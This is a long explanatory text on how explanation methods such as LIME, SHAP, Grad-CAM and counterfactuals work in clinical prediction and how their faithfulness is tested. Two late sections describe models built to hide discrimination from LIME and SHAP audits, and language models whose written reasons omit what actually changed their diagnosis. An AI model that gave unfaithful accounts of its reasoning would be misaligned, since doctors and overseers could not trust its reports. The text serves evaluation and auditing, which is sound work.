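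Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills each gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. The 10% is therefore the average prediction for those patients. Lactate alone adds 10 percentage points and the test count alone adds 4, but together they add 24, and an explanation has to divide the extra 10 points between the two features.

### LIME: a straight line near one patient

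LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It relies on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave almost like a simple weighted sum for patients who closely resemble each other. The software works as follows:

1. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record.
2. It runs the opaque model on each copy and stores the prediction.
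3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger for copies closer to the real patient.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted copies.

The weights of the features in that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, L is the weighted squared difference between the predictions of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The closeness weight is π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a copy's distance from the patient. The analyst chooses σ, the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

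That choice can change the answer. The four predictions above can serve as the copies, with an unknown feature treated as one that LIME has switched off. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting linear model gives lactate 15 points and the test count 9. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight, the figures are 16.7 and 10.7. As σ shrinks further, they approach 20 and 14, which add up to 34 points, although the predicted risk rose by only 24. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that LIME's contributions need not add up to the difference from the baseline, which makes it hard to check whether an explanation is complete.

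The five-leaf tree shows why the size of the neighbourhood matters. Our patient's lactate is 3.0 and the tree splits at 2.5. If LIME tries only lactate values between 2.6 and 3.4, the prediction never changes and lactate seems irrelevant. With a wider range, some copies fall below 2.5 and lactate becomes important. Both results describe the tree correctly over the range LIME tried.

For text, LIME removes words instead of changing numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A model that reads clinical notes could make the same mistake by relying on a cancer clinic's letterhead.

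For images, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out. Ribeiro and colleagues note that this cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the label depends on the colour of the whole picture and not on the presence of any patch. They also acknowledge that a linear model may not fit if the opaque model curves sharply even close to the patient. They suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the opaque one on the altered copies and showing users the result. If a clinical display omits this measurement, a doctor cannot tell whether the fit is good.

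### SHAP: dividing the prediction among the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to decide how players who win a prize together should divide it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the prize.

In the logistic regression example, the percentage points that a feature seemed to add depended on when we added it. Shapley's solution is to try every order and take the average. With two features there are only two orders:

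| Order | Lactate adds | Test count adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 14 (from 20% to 34%) |
| Test count first | 20 (from 14% to 34%) | 4 (from 10% to 14%) |
| Average | 15 | 9 |

Lactate's share is therefore 15 points and the test count's is 9, which add up to the 24-point rise from 10% to 34%. Each feature's share is what it adds alone plus half of the 10 extra points that the two produce together.

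The general formula for the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sum covers every possible S. The last bracket is the change in the prediction from adding i to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

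Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley's method is the only additive way to divide a prediction among features that has three properties. The shares add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature receives nothing (missingness), and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination (consistency). This is a strong argument for Shapley's method, but it does not determine how to fill in the missing values, and different ways of filling them in produce different predictions to divide.

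The number of predictions needed doubles with every extra feature. A model with 31 inputs, like the Epic index, would have more than two billion combinations. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, therefore tries only a sample of them. It then fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but takes the weights from Shapley's formula. It also forces the fit to match the average prediction and the patient's prediction exactly. In our example, these are 10% and 34%, and the fitted shares are again 15 and 9 percentage points.

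*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes TreeExplainer, a faster method for tree models. When a tree splits on a feature that is not in the current set, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results according to how many training patients took each branch. It computes exact Shapley values without trying each combination separately, so it has no sampling error. For a dataset of 3,939 people with kidney disease and 333 features, the paper estimates that a general-purpose method would have needed almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and more than three years for interaction values, which report the joint effect of each pair of features separately. For our patient, an interaction display would give lactate 10 points, the test count 4 and the pair 10.

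Analysts often combine the values from many patients to describe the whole model. The usual bar chart averages the size of each feature's contribution, so a feature that matters greatly to a few people can look unimportant. A beeswarm plot avoids this by drawing one dot per patient for each feature. Lundberg and colleagues used such plots on a mortality dataset of 14,407 Americans to find risk factors that were rare but had large effects.

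Papers often report "feature importance" without saying which kind. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* found that many studies did not distinguish SHAP from permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. SHAP divides a prediction among the features, and it can give a large share to a feature that makes the prediction worse.

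### What the 15 points do not mean

SHAP values do not measure what happens when somebody treats the patient, so the result does not show that lactate causes the patient's risk. The danger may come from a shortage of oxygen that also raises the lactate. A drug that cleared lactate from the blood without restoring the oxygen supply would lower the model's score and leave the patient just as ill. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* suggests that SHAP plots of variables such as lactic acid can help clinicians find targets for intervention, but clinicians could at most use such a plot to choose a question for a trial.

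If we removed the lactate value and kept the test count, the model's prediction would fall by 20 points, from 34% to 14%, so the 15 points do not even predict how the model would respond.

SHAP also can't show that 34% is the right risk. Suppose the true lactate was 1.3 and a fault in the pipeline changed it to 3.0. SHAP would still give lactate 15 points, and the total would still match the prediction.

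### Heat maps for scans

Methods for images usually produce a saliency map, which colours the regions that influenced the prediction. The best-known method, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters that respond to patterns. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image.

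To explain a prediction of pneumonia, Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the numbers in a feature map rose slightly. The average of these changes across the grid is the map's weight, α. The method then combines all the maps:

heat map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

A₁, A₂ and so on are the feature maps, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the scan and colours it.

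Suppose two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In one cell of the grid they respond with 4 and 3, so the cell scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and lights up. In another cell they respond with 1 and 5, which gives −0.5, and ReLU turns this into zero. The second cell contains evidence against pneumonia, but on the screen it looks the same as a cell where neither filter responded, so a radiologist needs a different display to see that evidence.

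Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 by 14. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would cover 2.5 cm, so the map could not outline a 1 cm nodule. Older methods calculate the effect of each pixel directly and produce much sharper pictures, but their maps for different answers can be nearly identical. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, one of these methods, guided backpropagation, highlighted almost the same pixels for both animals, while Grad-CAM separated them. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. It gave maps similar to Grad-CAM's but took far longer, because the network had to run again for each patch.

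Methods based on small changes can understate the importance of a region when the network is already certain, because changing that region slightly may hardly affect the score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, compared Grad-CAM with two methods that address this problem, Integrated Gradients and Score-CAM. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often all black, and changes it step by step into the real image, adding up each pixel's effect along the way. Score-CAM avoids gradients and weights each feature map by the network's confidence when that map masks the image.

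Some networks, including the transformers behind language models, use attention, a set of weights that control how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. Researchers display these weights as heat maps over a scan, a heart tracing or a clinical note. The weights are easy to obtain because the network already computes them, but each set covers only one step of a long calculation.

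### What would change the answer, and what would not

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for automated decisions about people, with three aims: to help them understand a decision, contest it or change a future one. The software typically searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

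λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

where x is the real record and λ sets how closely the new prediction must match the target.

Suppose the hospital sends an alert when the five-leaf tree predicts a risk of 20% or more, and our patient triggers one. Either a lactate of 2.4 or two tests instead of four would have prevented the alert, but an age of 65 would not.

The way the software measures distance determines which of the first two changes is smaller. In raw units, lactate changes by 0.6 and the test count by 2, so the lactate change is smaller. Many programs, however, divide each change by how much the feature usually varies. If lactate usually varies by 0.5 mmol/L and the number of tests by 2, the distances become 1.2 and 1.0, and the doctor sees an explanation that fewer tests would have prevented the alert. This explanation describes the model correctly but is useless as medical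 advice. Developers can forbid changes to features such as age or the number of tests, but they need medical knowledge to decide which ones.

Anchors, a later method from the team behind LIME, searches for conditions that are enough to keep the model's output the same. For our patient, one rule is "lactate of 2.5 or above and at least three tests". The model produces an alert for every patient who meets both conditions, whatever their age. With an opaque model, the software tests a candidate rule on many altered records and accepts it if the output stays the same in, say, 95% of them. Among the rules that pass, it gives priority to those that cover more patients.

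Unlike a list of LIME weights, an anchor specifies which patients it applies to. But it provides no information about patients the rule does not cover, and a patient close to a threshold may need a rule so specific that it covers almost nobody else. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes the use of anchors in rehabilitation, where therapists can check rules about muscle signals and movement.

### Similar cases and written reasons

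Doctors often reason from earlier patients, and software can imitate this by retrieving similar cases. Shortly before its final answer, the network produces a list of numbers for each scan. The software compares the list for a new scan with the stored lists for earlier scans, then displays the most similar scans with their diagnoses. The retrieved cases play no part in the prediction, which the network has already made, whereas a prototype network makes its prediction by comparing the new scan with old images.

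The share of cancers among the closest scans depends on which patients are in the library and how many cases the screen shows, so a doctor who learns that four of the five closest scans turned out to be cancer could be wrong to infer an 80% risk. A library from a specialist cancer centre would return more cancers than one from a screening programme, even if the network gave the new scan the same score. Software that retrieves only patients with the predicted diagnosis would be even more misleading, because every example would seem to confirm the prediction.

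Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences in two quite different ways. One is to put the output of another method into words. A program might send a language model the SHAP values for our patient and receive the sentence "The main reason is the raised lactate, which suggests poor circulation." The first half comes from SHAP. The language model added the second half from its general medical knowledge, and the prediction model may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

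The other way is to ask the model that made the diagnosis for its reasons. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, describe a study that had GPT-4 explain the reasoning behind each diagnosis from thyroid ultrasound. Such an answer can mention a nodule's shape or edge in terms a radiologist would use. But the model generates it as text, like any other answer, and no step compares the stated reasons with the computation that produced the diagnosis. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) warns that explanations from language models can contain invented or inaccurate information.

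Researchers can also apply the older methods to models that generate text. *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Breast Ultrasound Report Generation Using Vision-Language Transformers* used Grad-CAM to find the image regions behind a generated report, so that a reader could compare them with an outline of the tumour. It also used LIME to examine how changing regions of the scan, or recorded attributes such as the lesion's shape, affected the text.

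### Choices the analyst makes

Two analysts can explain the same prediction from the same model and get different results without either making a mistake. With SHAP, much depends on the background population, the patients whose values fill in for missing features. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's share is simple:

share = weight × (patient's value − average value in the background)

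In the logistic regression example, each lactate test added 0.2 to the log-odds, and our patient had four. If the analyst compares our patient with general-ward patients who average two tests, the test count contributes 0.2 × (4 − 2) = +0.4. If the comparison is with intensive-care patients who average six, it contributes −0.4. Both explanations are correct, even though the four tests raise the risk in one and lower it in the other, so readers cannot interpret a display that omits the comparison group.

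The analyst also decides whether to fill in features independently of one another. Doing so is convenient, but it can create impossible patients, such as one whose latest lactate is 3.0 and whose highest lactate of the day is 1.2. The model then makes predictions for records unlike any in its training data, and those predictions affect the explanation. The alternative is to use only values that fit with what is known about the patient, but then a feature the model never uses can receive a share of the credit because it is correlated with one the model does use.

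LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so a second run can give different figures. Halving the random error takes about four times as many samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. A hospital that needs an explanation for each patient every 15 minutes may have to accept fewer samples and noisier results.

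Integrated Gradients depends on the choice of baseline image because it multiplies each pixel's effect by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always receives zero credit. When a lung collapses, the escaped air appears as a dark area on the X-ray, so this baseline would give little credit to the area a radiologist looks for. A grey or blurred baseline would produce a different map.

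Finally, whoever makes the plot decides how many features to show. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found plots with 6 to 50 features, most often 20. In a model with 333 features, a plot of the top 20 leaves out 313, whose small contributions could add up to more than the largest bar. A single bar for "all other features" would at least show how much is missing.

### Which methods clinical researchers use

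SHAP is now the most common method for tables of patient data, and Grad-CAM is the most common for images. Of the 36 studies from 2020 to 2025 in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, 21 used SHAP, about 12 used Grad-CAM and about 11 used LIME, and some used more than one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Shiddik, 2026) counted SHAP in 38 of 70 publications, LIME in 21, Grad-CAM in 16 and attention in 14. Those figures are less reliable because some of the 70 publications are reviews. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) also found SHAP most often in its 62 studies.

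Fotopoulos and colleagues provide the largest count, with 371 studies of cancer imaging published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 305 relied on post-hoc methods alone. Within that group, 163 used visual explanations such as heat maps, and 111 used feature attributions such as SHAP. Only seven used text and six used examples, a category that includes counterfactuals. The choice also varied with the type of scan:

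| Type of scan | Studies | Used Grad-CAM | Used SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 139 | 29 | 50 |
| MRI | 104 | 30 | 22 |
| Mammography | 46 | 19 | 3 |

A likely reason for SHAP's lead in CT is that many CT models work from tables of measurements, which suit SHAP, instead of the images themselves. Other software first produces these measurements from the tumour's size, shape and texture.

These reviews searched for papers about explanation, so they cannot show how common explanation is. Reviews of whole clinical fields find it much less often. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that only 16 of 169 studies reported any explanation method or interpretable approach, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 40 of 213 did. SHAP is not the most common method in every field. *Machine Learning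 in Palliative Care* found 45 studies with simple rankings of feature importance, nine with SHAP, three with counterfactuals and one with LIME.

The models closest to our patient's case predict outcomes for people with sepsis in intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* found explanations in 64 studies, most often from SHAP, and lactate was among the predictors they commonly highlighted. But most of these studies used SHAP to rank features across all patients. A doctor could not learn from such a ranking that lactate accounted for 15 of the 24 points in this patient's score.

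*Prescribing a dose of transparency* attributes the repeated use of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to their popularity rather than to systematic comparison. Free software probably contributes to this repeated use, since an analyst can add a SHAP plot to a finished model with a few lines of code, whereas a useful counterfactual requires someone to decide which changes make medical sense.

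## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

Nobody has a correct explanation of an opaque model to compare with those from SHAP or Grad-CAM, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model. The popularity of these methods is not evidence of faithfulness either. Researchers therefore change the model, the patient's data or the explanation method, and check whether the explanation changes as it should. These checks can expose unfaithful explanations, though an explanation that passes them may still be unfaithful.

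### Randomising the model

A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing those weights with random numbers makes the predictions worthless and should completely change a faithful heat map. A map that stays the same cannot be showing what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) used this check on several kinds of heat map. They randomised image networks layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the wrong labels but can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

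Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed in both experiments. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and heart, and it could look convincing even if the network had learned nothing.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because the outline of a bird stayed visible in its map after much of the network had been replaced with random numbers. The outline remained because the method multiplies each pixel's effect by a number taken from the image. But randomising the weights had scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, a change that someone comparing the maps by eye could miss. When the researchers took this into account, the rank correlation between the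 original and randomised maps fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the check's results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing more than one object and networks trained to identify different objects. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to identify, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. A hospital would therefore learn more from running the check on its own model and scans than from a published list of methods that passed. Even then, a method that always highlighted the wrong lung could pass, as long as its map differed from the one for a random network.

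### Removing the important features

If an explanation picks out the right features, removing them should change the prediction a lot, and removing the others should change it only a little. In the two-feature model from the last section, removing lactate lowers our patient's predicted risk from 34% to 14%, while removing the test count lowers it only to 20%. An explanation that ranked the test count first would score poorly on this check.

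Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran this check on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records. They trained three neural networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They scored the explanations by

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

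Comprehensiveness is the fall in predicted probability after removing the features that the explanation rates as important, and sufficiency is the fall after removing all the others. The two combine into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). For our patient, an explanation that ranks lactate first scores 0.20 × (1 − 0.14) = 0.172, and one that ranks the test count first scores 0.14 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.112.

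The researchers tested each method on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and compared it with picking features at random.

| Method | How it rates features | Beat random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | Combines attention weights with gradients | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up effects on the way from a baseline record | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | Samples combinations of features | 9 of 9 |
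| GIM | Adjusts gradients to suit networks with attention | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares the network's internal numbers with those for a baseline | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a linear model near the patient | 6 of 9 |

Chefer's method works only on networks with an attention mechanism, which six of the nine had. It beat Integrated Gradients on four of those six and ran about 15 times faster.

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random choice on three of the nine networks, which makes their explanations useless there. LIME's result may partly reflect noise, since the study used only 200 samples for each explanation, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000. Fan and colleagues also call LIME and SHAP computationally infeasible, estimating that explaining all 137,778 predictions in the mortality data would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP. That is too slow for studying a whole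 population, but at about two seconds per prediction for LIME and eight for SHAP, both are fast enough for a hospital to explain individual alerts.

The main weakness of this check is that a record with missing or replaced values may not resemble any real patient's. The prediction may then fall because the record is strange, not because the feature was important. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative called Remove and Retrain, which trains a new model without the features. But this tests a different model from the one in use. If the analyst removed the latest lactate value, the new model might rely on the day's highest value and predict just as well, so the latest value would appear unimportant even if the model in use relied on it.

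With images, researchers can do the reverse and show the network only the highlighted regions. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* did this with chest X-rays and scored each map by how much of the original prediction its regions restored. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.735, randomly chosen regions 0.683, and Grad-CAM 0.594. The paper recommends caution with this measure because its results conflicted with another measure and with how the maps looked. One possible reason is that scattered pixels preserve the general appearance of an X-ray better than a single compact patch does. Even so, Grad-CAM passed Adebayo's check and scored below random regions on this one, so calling a method validated is of little use without naming the check it passed.

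### Repeating the explanation

Running LIME twice on the same patient shows how much its random sampling affects the explanation. Analysts can also change the patient's values very slightly and check that the explanation stays nearly the same. If it reverses when the lactate moves from 3.00 to 3.01, a doctor can't rely on it. But if the model's prediction itself jumps at that point, as the five-leaf tree's does at a lactate of 2.5, a faithful explanation should jump too.

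In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on four public health datasets. They used LIME, SHAP and Anchors to explain a random forest, an opaque model made of many decision trees. They also examined two models with built-in explanations: an explainable boosting machine and TabNet, a neural network that selects features for each patient. For the repeat check, they added a little random noise to every value and summed the changes in the features' contributions.

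| | Caesarean section | Diabetic retinopathy | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in LIME after noise | 0.0477 | 0.0428 | 0.0422 | 0.0672 |
| Change in SHAP after noise | 0.0002 | 0.0132 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 |
| LIME's linear model gives the same answer as the forest | 93.2% | 53.8% | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| Rank correlation between LIME and SHAP | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

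SHAP was clearly more stable than LIME. On the retinopathy data, LIME's linear model agreed with the forest barely more often than it would by chance, so its weights were little help in explaining the forest's decisions.

Anchors produced accurate but unstable rules. On the breast cancer data, with the required precision set at 90%, the rules were right for 99% of the patients they covered. But the rules before and after the noise had, on average, only 28% of their combined features in common. Several different rules can be correct for the same patient, so a doctor who sees one should not assume that the features it leaves out are unimportant. On the retinopathy data, the rules averaged 11 conditions and covered only 2% of patients.

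Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method, because an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score. TabNet's explanations on the breast cancer data changed by less than 0.0001 on average, but the model predicted correctly for only 43% of patients. The noise was also unrealistic, because the researchers added it even to codes for categories such as sex. Qureshi and colleagues therefore do not treat the scores as evidence of stability under realistic differences between patients.

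SHAP also scored a perfect 1.000 for reproducing the forest's predicted probabilities, but only because its shares always add up to the prediction. For our patient, a split of 0 and 24 points would pass this check, just as 15 and 9 would.

Hospitals also retrain their models, and the explanation for the same patient may change even if the new version is just as accurate. Suppose one version relies on the latest lactate value and the next on the highest value of the day, which is nearly always the same. A ranking of the features must then change between versions, be wrong about at least one of them, or leave the two values unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Showing the two lactate values as one group is probably the sensible choice for a clinical display.

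### Comparing methods with one another

Analysts often run two explanation methods and feel reassured if the results agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared most about whether the methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

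The researchers turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods on four datasets, none of them medical. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a common feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

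The scores depend heavily on the number of features. One dataset of criminal defendants had only seven, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two sets of five from seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random choices would average about 0.71. For images, the results depended on the size of the regions being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on large patches, while Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

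In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When explanations disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time. This preference is evidence of SHAP's reputation but does not show that its explanations are true to the model.

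The clinical results from Qureshi and colleagues show the same problem. When LIME and SHAP explained the same forest on the retinopathy data, their rankings of the top features were almost unrelated. If a paper had reported only one of the two methods, readers would not have known that they disagreed.

Two SHAP explanations can also differ because the analysts chose different background populations, which changes the total as well as the shares. For our patient's prediction of 34%:

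- If the background patients average 10%, there are 34 − 10 = 24 points to share out.
- If they average 30%, perhaps because they come from intensive care, there are only 34 − 30 = 4.

Analysts therefore need to use the same background before they treat a difference between methods or hospitals as a sign of unfaithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This could make a model easier to describe, but agreement is still weak evidence that the explanations are true to the model. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, both rely on altered records, so they could agree because they make the same mistake.

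### Comparing heat maps with experts' outlines

A natural way to check a scan's heat map is to ask radiologists to outline the disease and see whether the map highlights the same area. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) did this for ten conditions and seven heat-map methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own to provide a human benchmark for the maps.

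The study used two scores. The first is the area where two outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover, so two outlines of equal size that overlap by half score 0.33. The second, the hit rate, is the share of maps whose hottest point lies inside the reference outline. The main comparison used only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the condition, so that wrong diagnoses would not count against the maps.

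Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower, and on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. But for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists'.

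The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of its heat map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. A radiologist who judged the network by these maps would have seriously underestimated its performance.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the network or the heat-map method may cause a poor match. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the drain and score worse than an unfaithful map that highlighted the lung. Comparison with experts therefore measures plausibility. It can identify maps that would mislead a radiologist about where the disease is, but it can't establish whether a map is true to the network. *Saliency-Bench* has the same limitation, as it compares maps with annotations on eight image datasets,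 including disease and cancer images.

### What attributions can hide or leave open

LIME and SHAP explain a model using its predictions for altered records, which the model may treat differently from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building models that decided real cases purely by race or gender. They report that neither method flagged race or gender as important. The experiments used criminal justice, crime and credit data and assumed a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor, so they show that such deception is possible but not how often it happens. An auditor can guard against it by comparing a model's predictions for real patients from different groups, because the models still discriminated on real cases.

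A more general problem does not require any deception. Suppose a model uses only lactate and predicts an average risk of 10% for the background patients. Our patient has a lactate of 3.0 and a predicted risk of 34%. Here are two possible models:

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 30% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 34% | 34% |
| 3.2 | 38% | 30% |

SHAP gives lactate 24 points in both models, because 34 − 10 = 24. But a slightly higher lactate would raise the predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B. A doctor who saw "lactate: +24" would naturally assume the model behaved like model A.

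Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result. They considered anyone who uses only a feature's attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near the patient, such as rising or falling. For SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

in the worst case. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing. The proof makes these assumptions:

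- The shares add up to the prediction minus the background average.
- If the model simply adds up separate curves, each feature's share depends only on its own curve.
- The feature can take many values, and the background includes some that are well away from the patient's.
- The model could have almost any shape away from the patient, as neural networks can.
- The user knows nothing else about the model, and the rule for reading the attribution has to work for every model of that type.

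The result does not apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer. It also doesn't mean that SHAP calculates its shares incorrectly. The shares account for the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, but doctors and developers often want to know how a small change in an input would affect the prediction.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on ordinary neural networks with eight datasets. They tested whether the attributions showed which way the output would move if a feature increased, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

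Their remedy is to run the model again. An analyst who wants to know what it would predict for a lactate of 2.8 can enter 2.8. This takes two predictions, requires no theory of attribution and gives an exact answer about the model.

### Checking a language model's written reasons

Researchers can test a model's written reasons by changing the input and checking whether the reasons mention what changed the answer, even though there are no shares to add up or pixels to compare. Suppose a language model reads our patient's notes and diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A researcher then adds a sentence saying that the referring doctor suspects a clot in the lung. If the diagnosis changes to a clot but the written reasons mention only the heart rate and oxygen level, they omit the sentence that changed the answer.

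If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a researcher can change one step, for example from "the lactate is raised" to "the lactate is normal", and let the model continue. If the diagnosis stays the same, it probably did not depend on that step. This check is impossible when the model writes its explanation after the diagnosis, because that explanation cannot have affected the diagnosis.

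Both checks are better at finding unfaithful reasons than at confirming faithful ones. An explanation that includes the referring doctor's suspicion may still leave out other influences that nobody thought to test. Asking doctors whether the reasons are medically sound tests whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful, and language models are very good at producing plausible medical prose.

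### The "false hope" argument

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam wrote in *The Lancet Digital Health* about the "false hope" of current approaches to explainable AI in health care. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises part of their argument, which is that explanations can help people study a model in general but not judge a single prediction. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, so they fall back on intuition.

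According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi had argued in a talk the year before that seemingly transparent advice can make doctors overconfident. Ghassemi said doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, such as when a patient differs from the people in the training data, but still saw explanations as useful for auditing models for flaws and bias.

Cinà and colleagues accept much of the criticism, especially for images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, we don't know whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But they argue that hospital records are different, because a feature such as glucose has a clear meaning and a doctor can consider whether it should matter. They also compare explanations with p-values, which researchers often misuse but have not abandoned, and they recommend addressing misuse through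 better training and design.

The point about hospital records is only partly convincing. A doctor knows what "lactate" means, but the example of models A and B shows that the doctor may still misunderstand how the model uses it. Training would help only if it taught doctors which questions an attribution can't answer.

The case for giving explanations to developers is much stronger. Cinà and colleagues suggest that explanations could help developers discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. *Clinical deployment environments* recommends explanations for troubleshooting and audits but acknowledges that they cannot yet show whether a model's recommendation is correct. *AutoPrognosis 2.0* adds that developers can use explanations to look for leakage, in which the training data contain information that would not be available when the prediction is needed.

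Developers can tolerate imperfect explanations because they can test them. When LIME suggested that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", anyone with access to the classifier could delete the word from the text and run the classifier again. A false alarm would have taken a few minutes to rule out. A doctor with a deteriorating patient usually has neither the time nor the software for such a test. Even developers should not treat an explanation that shows nothing suspicious as proof that a model is safe, because the method may have missed the feature they are worried about.

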